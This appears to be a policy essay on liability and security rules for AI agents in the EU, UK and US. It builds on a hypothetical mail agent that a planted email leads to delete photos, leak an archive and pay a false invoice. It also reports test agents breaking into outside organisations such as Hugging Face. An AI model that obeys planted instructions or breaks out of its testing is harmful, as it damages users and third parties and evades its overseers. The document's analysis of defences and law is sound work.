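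### How a victim could prove her case

The woman still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. On her own, she can show little more than that her photos are gone and that a strange invoice arrived that morning.

This may be enough for the claimant to obtain evidence under Article 9. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in a form she can understand. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

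Even the logs may not show what went wrong, since the developer itself may not know why a model followed the instructions in one email but not in another. Under Article 10, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. An obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage also creates a presumption. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

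This is a large improvement for victims, especially in countries where parties seldom have to hand over documents. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty to disclose evidence goes beyond existing Belgian rules, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumptions easier to obtain than under the directive, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

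However, a developer that shows a need for the woman's evidence can also ask for its disclosure. With a local agent, most of the evidence is on her laptop, so she might have to give the company access to part of the mailbox she is suing over.

### Which agents, and in which countries

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products, including most agents now in use, stay under the 1985 rules. But the directive treats a product as new if it is substantially modified, including by an update. An agent from 2025 that was updated in February 2027 to make payments would probably count as new, unless its maker had foreseen that change in its original risk assessment.

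A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and many governments are late. When Reed Smith counted in the late summer of 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft, but five days before the deadline the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

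A private person generally cannot rely on an unimplemented directive against a company, so until Spain implements this one, a victim there would have to sue under the old law or claim against the state for the delay. Judges must read the old law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Spain is among the countries furthest behind on liability, even though its data-protection authority has published some of Europe's strictest advice on mail agents.

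Suing is also harder when the maker is outside the EU. The woman can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU, if there is one. But a program downloaded straight from an American website may have no importer, and she may have to enforce a European judgment in the United States.

### Free software made outside business

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Legislators wanted to protect volunteers, who could hardly publish code if every download exposed them to unlimited liability. The exemption normally covers non-profit organisations. The directive still applies to software that a business gives away, and to software supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security or compatibility. Januschewsky, who develops software himself, doubts that a free tool on a company's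 website would be exempt.

OpenClaw's non-profit status suggests that it is exempt, but a claimant could argue from its close ties to OpenAI that the project serves that company's business. The directive does not make clear how much corporate support turns a free project into a commercial activity. On the ordinary reading, the foundation is exempt, so the woman with a local OpenClaw again has no claim against the people who chose its defaults.

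She may be able to sue other companies. A company that builds exempt software into its own commercial product is liable for that software's defects, so a phone maker that shipped OpenClaw as its assistant would be liable for defects in OpenClaw. This gives companies a reason to check and repair open-source code before they sell it. If she had connected OpenClaw to a commercial model, she could also try to sue the model's provider, since the model is software and therefore a product. She would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the provider would blame OpenClaw for giving the model access to everything.

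### The photos count, the archive and the money do not

Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

The deleted photos are covered. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union list files deleted from a hard drive as an example of covered damage, and compensation includes the cost of restoring them. However, data used even partly for professional purposes is excluded. If the woman also used the pictures to advertise a small business, she could claim nothing for them, although she could claim for a damaged laptop she used for both personal and business purposes.

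Losing photos that she can recover for free, from a backup or by downloading them again, is not automatically a material loss. This limits her claim, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to prevent the harm. An agent that moves deleted files to a recycle bin for thirty days costs little to build and would prevent most such claims. This is the clearest case of liability encouraging a safeguard without a regulator having to specify it.

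If the photos can't be recovered, she may receive little compensation. Family pictures have no market price, and the directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law. The law firm Covington (2025, updated June 2026) reported that Germany's draft law allowed such compensation under general civil-law principles. Those principles mostly limit it to injuries to a person's body, health or freedom, so a German court would probably award little or nothing for the photos' sentimental value. The new directive drops the old one's €500 threshold for property damage, so people can at least claim small data-recovery costs.

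The leaked archive is not covered. Recital 20 distinguishes the destruction of data from a leak and leaves leaks to data-protection law, which has its own rules on compensation. The one narrow exception is personal injury, which includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a person whose exposed letters led to a diagnosed illness might have a claim. Her correspondents could claim on the same basis, since any injured person may sue, whether or not they bought the product.

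The lost money is not covered either. Under recital 24, pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without damage to a person, property or data, does not by itself trigger liability, and the agent damaged nothing when it paid the wrong person. The woman could claim financial losses that followed from covered damage. For example, if the agent had destroyed the only copy of a concert ticket, she could claim the price of a new one.

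ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported in October that JPMorgan's terms leave losses caused by a client's AI agent with the client, and noted that the directive does not make the agent's seller pay for lost money either. A bank can fairly argue for such a term because it did not choose the agent, cannot inspect it and receives an instruction that looks genuine. But the developer could have stopped the payment at the lowest cost, and neither the bank's terms nor the directive makes it cover the loss.

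The directive leaves other claims open. Under European rules on digital content, a trader must supply consumers with reasonably secure software, and must repair it or refund the price if it isn't. Whether a victim can also recover the money she lost depends on national contract law, and if she paid nothing for her agent, there is no price to refund. European payment law makes banks refund unauthorised payments, but it is uncertain whether a payment is unauthorised when the customer's own agent makes it with the access she gave it. American rules on electronic transfers may deny her a refund, because they do not treat a transfer as unauthorised if it comes from someone to whom she gave access, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

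### The liability law that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered a wider range of claims, including those under ordinary national fault rules, which in some countries cover lost money. Claimants would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The directive would also have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to get. It would have helped the woman more in France, where careless people generally owe compensation for financial loss, than in Germany, where they often do not.

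The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). The EU therefore has no separate civil liability system for AI.

The argument resumed after AI agents broke into outside organisations during testing in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October that divided the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and added, "We call it cheap, dangerous junk". She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of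 AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that supporters of more regulation were living on "a completely different planet". She argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

Kokalari's point about timing is partly persuasive, because legislators who add a law before the last one has taken effect cannot know what is missing, and companies have to pay lawyers for both. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the Act works through obligations and fines, and doesn't give someone who has lost money a right to compensation from the developer. The product liability directive is a better answer to the Socialists and Greens, but it doesn't cover lost money or leaked mail.

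The division does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that the members who see gaps in the law include Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc notes that he did so after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The debate is mostly about such attacks on outsiders, and a law written for them could easily do nothing for a consumer whose agent pays a false bill.

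### American law is harder on the victim

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenage boy's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design. The ruling is encouraging for claimants, but that case involved a death, and American courts treat the kinds of losses the woman suffered much less generously.

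One obstacle is the economic-loss rule, which generally bars product-liability and negligence claims for purely financial losses and leaves people to rely on contract law instead. In the leading Supreme Court case, *East River* (1986), defective turbines had damaged only themselves, and the companies operating the ships could not recover their repair costs and lost income in tort. The reasoning is that buyers and sellers can divide financial risks in their contract, while unlimited liability for every lost dollar could ruin a manufacturer. That reasoning suits shipping companies better than consumers who click "I agree" on terms they did not negotiate. States apply the rule with various exceptions, but the loss from the false invoice looks like the kind it bars. The claim for the photos could depend on whether the court regards digital files as property.

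To sue in federal court over the leak, the woman must have standing, which means she must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses to claim damages for the false flags. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that never materialised. The woman has a stronger case for standing than they did because a criminal has her letters, but federal appeals courts differ on how much evidence of misuse the victim of a leak must provide. She may do better in a state court, where the requirements can be looser.

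Terms of service can also block claims. Those for consumer software often exclude liability for lost data, cap damages at the price paid and send disputes to private arbitration. American courts rarely let sellers of new products disclaim liability for injuries to people, but they enforce such limits much more readily for other losses, which are the kind a mail agent usually causes. Companies can also use arbitration clauses to prevent customers from suing as a group. The Supreme Court upheld that practice in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Few people will arbitrate alone over such a sum, so the developer rarely has to pay. The European directive forbids contractual limits on liability and lets organisations sue on behalf of victims. The woman's correspondents never accepted any terms, so they don't face this obstacle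 in America either.

Some members of Congress want to change these rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it could cover the false invoice. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would make little difference to a household. It would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about those systems.

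At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they argued this would give companies more incentive to fight attacks by rogue agents. This is Calabresi's argument applied to AI. But the senators would make users of AI liable as well as its makers. Without a careful definition of misuse, a person whose hijacked agent sent malicious mail to her contacts could be sued or prosecuted.

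### What insurers can add

Insurance can make liability work better. A developer may be unable to pay a rare but enormous claim, in which case victims go uncompensated and the threat of liability gives the developer little reason to take precautions. An insurer can pay the claim. Because its own money is at stake, it also has a reason to inspect developers' precautions, and it can charge less to those that limit what their agents do.

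To set a premium, an insurer estimates the likely losses and adds a margin for its costs and uncertainty. Agents make this difficult because there are few past claims to learn from and a single flaw can affect every user at once. Suppose a million users each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1,000 in a year. The insurer can expect to pay close to $10 million, with little variation. If instead there is a 1% chance that one flaw costs all of them $1,000, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion if that happens. It must hold far more capital to cover the same average loss, so it will charge more, cap what it pays or refuse to provide cover.

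Some insurers have begun refusing to cover damage caused by AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Standard American general-liability policies already exclude electronic data from their definition of tangible property, so they may not pay for deleted photos even without an AI exclusion. In Europe the directive has widened what developers may owe, and their existing policies may not cover the added liability. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product, cyber and professional policies cover liability for lost data, and an insurance-trade notice, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns German brokers that businesses may have gaps in their cover from 9 December.

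Other insurers have begun to cover AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, and an American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance for agents with a security standard and audits. Such arrangements could reward developers for safer designs. However, both companies sell to businesses, and a flat premium would weaken a developer's incentive to improve its default settings, because it would pay the same however safe they were.

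The directive does not require developers to carry insurance. It only calls for the European Commission to report on whether such insurance is available, first by December 2030. Until then, a start-up with a popular agent and little money can release it uninsured. If one flaw then wipes a million photo libraries, users will be able to recover only a share of the company's remaining money.

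## The case for security requirements before sale

Liability does little for the customers of a start-up that goes bankrupt, and nothing for people who never learn that their email archives have leaked. Supporters of product rules conclude that the law should require a minimum level of security before an agent is released.

Supporters of these requirements argue that buyers can't be expected to test an agent's security. Buyers aren't expected to test a kettle's wiring, and an agent is harder to test because it may work perfectly until an attacker sends it a message. Requiring developers to include the $2 safeguard described earlier would work even if no victim ever traced her loss. And if every mail agent had to ask before paying a new recipient, no developer would lose customers to competitors whose agents don't ask.

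The EU's legislators accepted much of this reasoning in the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). In its first recital, they justified the law by the many vulnerabilities in digital products, the patchy supply of updates, and users' lack of the information they need to choose secure products. The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network, along with the remote processing it needs. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to tell the authorities when criminals exploit their agents, but the Act's main duties, including the duty to build secure products, do not apply until 11 December 2027.

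### What makers will have to build

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. The law firm CMS explains that a company that builds someone else's AI model into its product is the manufacturer of that product, whether it rents the model or downloads an open one. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, points out that the company's location makes no difference. A Californian start-up that sells Europeans a mail agent running on OpenAI's model is therefore responsible for the agent as its manufacturer.

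A manufacturer's central duty under the Act is to assess its product's risks and make the product secure enough to meet them. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance does not bind courts, but national authorities will probably follow it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, a manufacturer may not decide what is secure enough by its own tolerance for risk, its commercial strategy or its costs. It could not defend leaving out the $2 safeguard by showing that the safeguard would have saved only 50 cents. If no available measure adequately addresses a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the design, drop a function or narrow the product's purpose. A mail agent that cannot reliably resist injections, for example, might have to lose the ability to send messages without approval, which is one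 of the options under Meta's rule of two.

A warning to users is not enough either. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a commentary by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, gives the example of a product whose documentation tells customers to use it only in trusted networks. That warning does not replace a proper login. By the same logic, warning users about prompt injection would not replace a limit on what the agent can send.

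Annex I lists the security properties a product must have. They apply "where applicable" and on the basis of the risk assessment (wording reprinted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025), so a manufacturer can leave one out if it can justify doing so. No authority can enforce the list before December 2027, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Annex I requirement | What it could mean for the mail agent |
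|---|---|
| Secure default settings | The sandbox is on, and payments are off until the user enables them |
| Protection against unauthorised access | Only the owner can give orders |
| Protection of data, commands and settings from changes the user did not authorise | A stranger's email cannot trigger a deletion or a payment |
| Data minimisation | The agent reads today's mail, not fifteen years of it |
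| Fewer openings for attack, and limits on the damage | Few outgoing connections; deleted photos go to a recycle bin |
| Records of access and changes | A log shows what left the mailbox and when |
| Security updates, automatic by default where applicable | Flaws disappear without any action by the user |

The requirement to protect commands is especially useful because it could cover all three losses. Data-protection law is a poor fit for the false invoice, and the product liability directive does not cover the lost money or the leaked letters. Under Annex I, it does not matter whether the attacker's command led to a leak, a deletion or a payment. A maker could argue that the woman had authorised the agent to pay her bills, but that permission did not extend to a stranger choosing which bills it paid.

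Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product, if that is shorter. They can stop fixing old versions once users can move to a new one without extra cost, which suits software that changes as often as agents do.

A manufacturer that breaks the main rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €1 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €25 million, compared with €40 million under the GDPR's higher tier of fines. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product, and from December 2027 consumer organisations can bring joint actions over breaches that harm consumers. The fines go to the state, not to victims, though a breach can help the woman prove a defect in a liability claim.

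For agents that reach the market before 11 December 2027, the main duties apply only if the maker substantially modifies them after that date. An update that lets a mail agent make payments would probably count as a substantial modification, as under the product liability directive. Even then, the maker has to bring only the modified part into compliance, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had asked the Commission to clarify this point. The maker would have to secure the new payment function but could perhaps leave the old function that deletes photos as it was.

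### Websites, rented models and free software

The Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own devices. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary, explains that phone apps and browser extensions therefore count as products. A service that people use only through a web browser doesn't count unless it supports another product's functions.

If the woman opens her mail agent on a website, the Cyber Resilience Act does not protect her. If she installs the same company's app, the Act covers both the app and the company's servers behind it. This distinction is odd, since the same email could fool the agent either way. But a company will probably run both versions on the same servers, so web users may benefit from improvements that the Act requires only for the app. A web-only agent also still falls under the GDPR. The Act is most useful for programs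 on the user's own computer, whose makers often have no duties under the GDPR.

Servers count as part of a product if they process data remotely, the product could not perform one of its functions without them, and the manufacturer developed their software or was responsible for developing it. Anthropic makes both the Claude Cowork program and the model that directs it, so the model's servers are probably part of the product. A start-up that rents another company's model is not responsible for developing it, so the model is more like a bought-in component, which the start-up must choose and check with care. This is difficult because, as CMS warns, the provider can change the model overnight and invalidate the assumptions behind the start-up's security.

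The treatment of free software matters most for OpenClaw. The guidance applies much the same test as the product liability directive. Someone who gives software away has not placed it on the market unless they make money from it in some other way, such as using it to sell other services. The Act's recitals treat a non-profit's open-source work as non-commercial if the organisation spends any surplus on its non-profit aims. Donations from companies do not by themselves change this. The OpenClaw Foundation is therefore probably not a manufacturer.

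The foundation may instead be an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Microsoft's use of OpenClaw's technology in Scout and OpenAI's donations both suggest that it is. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. The EU cybersecurity agency's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (ENISA, 2026) adds that stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. But the authorities cannot fine stewards, and Annex I does not apply to them, so the foundation could lawfully leave OpenClaw's sandbox off by default.

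Under the guidance, whoever publishes free software and has primary control over its development and releases is responsible for it. Steinberger still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions while working for OpenAI, so regulators could ask whether OpenAI, rather than the foundation, really controls the project and uses it to sell its models. That case would be hard to win, because under the recitals neither funding nor code from a manufacturer is enough to make a project commercial. By contrast, a company that builds OpenClaw into its own product has the full duties of a manufacturer.

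### Who checks an agent, and against what

For most products, the manufacturer does its own assessment and then applies the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU rules. The Act is stricter with "important" products, which fall into two classes. In class I, the lower class, a manufacturer can still assess its own product if it follows a harmonised standard. This is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and products that meet it are presumed to comply with the Act. Without such a standard or a recognised equivalent, the manufacturer must pay an independent body to assess the product.

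Springlex's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), a reprint of the EU's detailed product list, shows that class I includes browsers "with AI agent integration". Class I also includes operating systems and general-purpose smart-home assistants. The definition of these assistants includes standalone software that takes requests in ordinary language and provides access to other services or controls connected devices "in residential settings". A mail agent on a family laptop might fit this definition, depending on which words "in residential settings" modifies. Its maker will probably deny that it fits, because the class depends on a product's core function, and sorting mail is not obviously a smart-home function.

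| Agent | Does the Act apply? | Who checks it before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Used only on a website | Generally no | Nobody under this Act |
| Installed mail agent | Yes | Probably its own maker |
| Browser with a built-in agent | Yes, in class I | An independent body, unless a suitable standard appears |
| Smart-home assistant | Yes, in class I | Its maker if it follows a cited standard, otherwise an independent body |
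| Free OpenClaw download | Probably only the steward's duties | Nobody under this Act |

The standards are meant to translate Annex I into tests, but none deals specifically with agents. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, was writing seventeen standards for particular products, including browsers, operating systems and routers, but none for agents. ETSI's working group had deliberately left browsers with agents out of the browser standard.

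In March 2026, a participant in a session at the web-standards body W3C asked whether the browser standard covered "agentic things", according to the minutes, *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617* (2026). The answer was a definition that includes browsers with AI agents. The final draft of ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), from August, quotes the same definition from EU law but then, a few paragraphs on, excludes browsers with AI agents. The gap that Nannini and colleagues found was therefore still there four months later. ETSI submitted the draft for public comment and a vote, so it could still change.

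The timetable has also slipped. By 27 July 2026 the EU had cited no harmonised standards under the Act, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The same site's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* gives the revised deadlines: 31 October 2026 for the two core standards on secure development and handling vulnerabilities, 31 December 2026 for the product standards, and 30 October 2027 for the remaining general standards. An agent without its own product standard will depend heavily on the general standards, and the last of these are due only six weeks before the law applies in full, which leaves very little time to redesign an agent.

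For browsers, the missing standard makes the check formally stricter, because the maker of an agent browser must go to an independent body. The maker would find it hard to avoid this by following the browser standard for ordinary browsing and adding its own measures for the agent. Orrick describes such a route for functions that a standard does not cover, but ETSI's draft excludes the whole agent browser, not just its agent. The independent body would then have to judge resistance to injection without an agreed European test.

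The maker of an installed mail agent outside the listed classes can approve it without using a standard or getting an outside check. This is the weakest part of the case for rules before sale, because the law sets minimum requirements in advance, but often only the maker checks that the product meets them until an authority asks to see the file.

Individual countries cannot easily fill this gap. To keep a single market, the Act bars them from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for the sale of products on matters it already covers. Spain's data-protection authority can still tell controllers to follow the rule of two, but Spain could not require every mail agent to follow it before being sold.

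### Is a successful injection reportable?

The reporting duty already applies, even to agents that went on sale years ago. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and normally to ENISA.

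The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. The fake electrician's email seems to count as this kind of exploitation, since its author was malicious and the woman had not agreed to the attack. But it is unclear whether a model's tendency to follow planted instructions is a "vulnerability".

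The definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit. CMS treats indirect prompt injection as a vulnerability that typically arises when a company connects a model to emails, documents or web pages. OpenClaw's maintainers take a narrower view and close reports that show only an injection. They have a point, because Annex I forbids the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If susceptibility to injection by email counted as one, selling almost any mail agent might be illegal from December 2027.

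No court has ruled on the question, but the more sensible approach is to look at the whole product. The Act calls a vulnerability exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. If the model obeys the email but a separate control stops the archive from leaving, the attack has failed and there is probably nothing to report. If the archive leaves, the missing control is a weakness that a criminal has exploited, and the maker should report it. On this reading, the maker could also finish the process without a perfect model by blocking the route by which the data left, as makers usually did with the leaks on Willison's list.

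Even on this reading, many injections will go unreported. The online guide *Actively exploited vulnerability* explains that researchers' demonstrations do not trigger the reporting duty, because good-faith testing is not malicious. PromptArmor's demonstration that an injection could make Claude Cowork upload files would not by itself require the maker to notify the authorities, though the maker would still have to handle the flaw once Annex I applies.

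The duty also depends on what the maker knows, because the 24 hours begin when the maker is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that an attack has taken place. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer's complaint can lead to that point. But the woman has to notice the leak before she can complain, and the maker of an agent on her laptop may have no record of what the agent sent. Authorities will also struggle to spot late reports, because the platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability.

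Still, the Act requires a manufacturer that learns of an attack to inform the affected users as well as the authorities. For a commercial agent that runs entirely on a laptop, this may be the only legal requirement that anyone tell the owner about a leak. The warning could also lead other users to install a fix before they receive the same email.

### Why the AI Act misses most household agents

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses, as attackers do with prompt injection. Whether an agent is high-risk, and so covered, depends on what people use it for. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same technology is high-risk when it screens job applicants but not when it summarises meeting notes. The high-risk list includes uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing,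 but not sorting a household's mail or paying its bills. The maker of a general-purpose agent can try to stay outside Article 15 by excluding the listed uses in its terms and blocking them in the software.

The maker of a personal mail agent therefore mostly has transparency duties under the AI Act, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system. This is frustrating because the work on Article 15 is directly relevant. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft security standard for high-risk systems illustrates least privilege with an email agent that needs permission to read mail but not to send or delete it. The draft is also meant to address where a system should enforce such limits, which matters because fooling the model does not remove a limit enforced outside it. A maker of consumer agents could follow the standard voluntarily, but Article 15 gives it no reason to.

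The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The standards were running late, so companies would otherwise have had to comply without them. The delay makes little difference to households, because Article 15 would not have applied to most of their agents.

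The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which most agents run. Providers must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and keep the models themselves secure. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can count towards that classification. These duties could help the woman indirectly, since a model tested against injections is likely to be safer in every agent that uses it. The duties do not determine whether a particular agent can delete her photos without asking, because the agent's maker sets its permissions.

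The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are an early test of these rules, but they concern agents that escaped from the companies' own tests, not products that households had installed. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so the inquiries may show how far the duties on models apply inside a company's laboratory and how much evidence the Commission can obtain. This would help organisations such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's test agents broke into. Even a large fine, however, would not establish how a mail agent should treat an electrician's invoice. The companies had every reason to contain their test agents, but a mail agent has to read strangers' messages to be useful.

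### Britain's narrower rules

Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to avoid shared default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws, and say how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The rules cover a smart speaker with a built-in assistant but not an agent downloaded to a laptop. None of the three requirements would stop a prompt injection attack.

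The government's code of practice on the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, addresses the problem much more directly. It lists indirect prompt injection among the risks particular to AI and recommends that developers limit the permissions they give to AI systems. ETSI later based a technical standard on it. But the code is voluntary and carries no penalty for developers who ignore it. British households may gain more from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A British company that sells its agent in the EU must comply with the act there, and it has little reason to maintain a less secure version for customers at home.

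### The danger of a checklist

Opponents of such rules doubt that a standard can keep up with agents. Committees take years to agree on a text, while attackers can reword an email in seconds. Nannini and colleagues found that two of the main surveys of attacks on agents had appeared too late for the drafters of the AI Act's security standard to use. Standards also encourage companies to focus on passing the tests. ETSI's draft standard for browsers runs to 148 pages and sets out the preparation, activities, evidence and verdict for each test. A company could pass every test and still release an agent that follows an attacker's instructions in an invoice. Large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, so the rules might do more to protect established companies from competition than to protect users.

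The Cyber Resilience Act has some safeguards against this. Its requirements describe results rather than techniques, and standards are only one way to meet them. Manufacturers must keep their risk assessments up to date. Under the Commission's guidance, they must also review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than mechanically repeat the same ones. Authorities can act against a product that presents a significant risk even if it complies with the Act.

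Standards bodies can also choose requirements that keep working as attacks change. A list of forbidden phrases would be out of date within days. A thirty-day recycle bin lets users recover photos that an agent deletes, and a limit on how much mail an agent can send to an unfamiliar address reduces how much data it can leak. Both work regardless of how an attacker's email is worded. ETSI could write requirements like these for agents now, without waiting for researchers to solve prompt injection.

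These answers depend on authorities having the staff to test agents themselves. An authority without that staff will have to rely on the maker's own file, which may report a pass on every test.

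## The case for enforcing existing consumer law and adding no new rules

An authority that lacks the staff to test AI agents before sale can still investigate an agent after it has harmed people. The United States has mostly policed consumer software this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that Congress passed in 1938. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wants to try applying that ban to AI agents before anyone writes new rules.

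Ferguson's position is appealing because the FTC can apply a broad ban on misleading and harming consumers without first settling questions that the European laws raise, such as whether an agent's maker is a controller or whether a website counts as a product with digital elements. The ban also covers attacks that lawmakers did not foresee. In Ferguson's view, a company is responsible for what its tools do, even if it calls them autonomous.

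Ferguson also warned that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would "further entrench Big Tech incumbents", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Pick Wants to Avoid AI Crackdown, Target ‘Censorship’*. For example, if detailed rules required a security assessment that costs $1 million, a company with 50 million users would pay 2 cents per user, while a start-up with 20,000 users would pay $50 per user. In September 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law so that they can agree on limits to AI development. His suspicion is reasonable because those companies would also advise on the rules, although a company that fears a reckless race might honestly want both regulation and an exemption.

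### From the Rytr dissent to Austin

Rytr sold an AI writing service with more than 40 tools, including one that drafted product reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, accused the company of giving its customers the means to deceive people. Rytr settled by promising to drop the tool. Ferguson, at the time an ordinary commissioner, objected in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr. He argued that the FTC's theory would also make lawbreakers of companies that make pencils and word processors. He would hold the seller of a product with honest uses liable only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law. He also called the FTC's move into AI regulation "premature".

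On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had deceived customers about what its AI could do. So from the start he treated a seller's false claims far more severely than a product's potential for misuse.

As chairman, Ferguson turned the dissent into policy. The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). In April 2026 he asked senators for a federal privacy law that the FTC could enforce, but he did not want the agency to "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*, 2026). By August the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was describing a "dual approach", in which the FTC pursued false claims about AI but had cut back on cases about what AI products do. This shift is bad for people who own mail agents,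 because an agent's vulnerability to planted instructions is a fault in the product, whatever the advertising promised.

Attitudes changed after AI agents under test broke into outside organisations in summer 2026. Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, two years after his dissent. His central point, quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, was that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports him adding that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails showed it had followed instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

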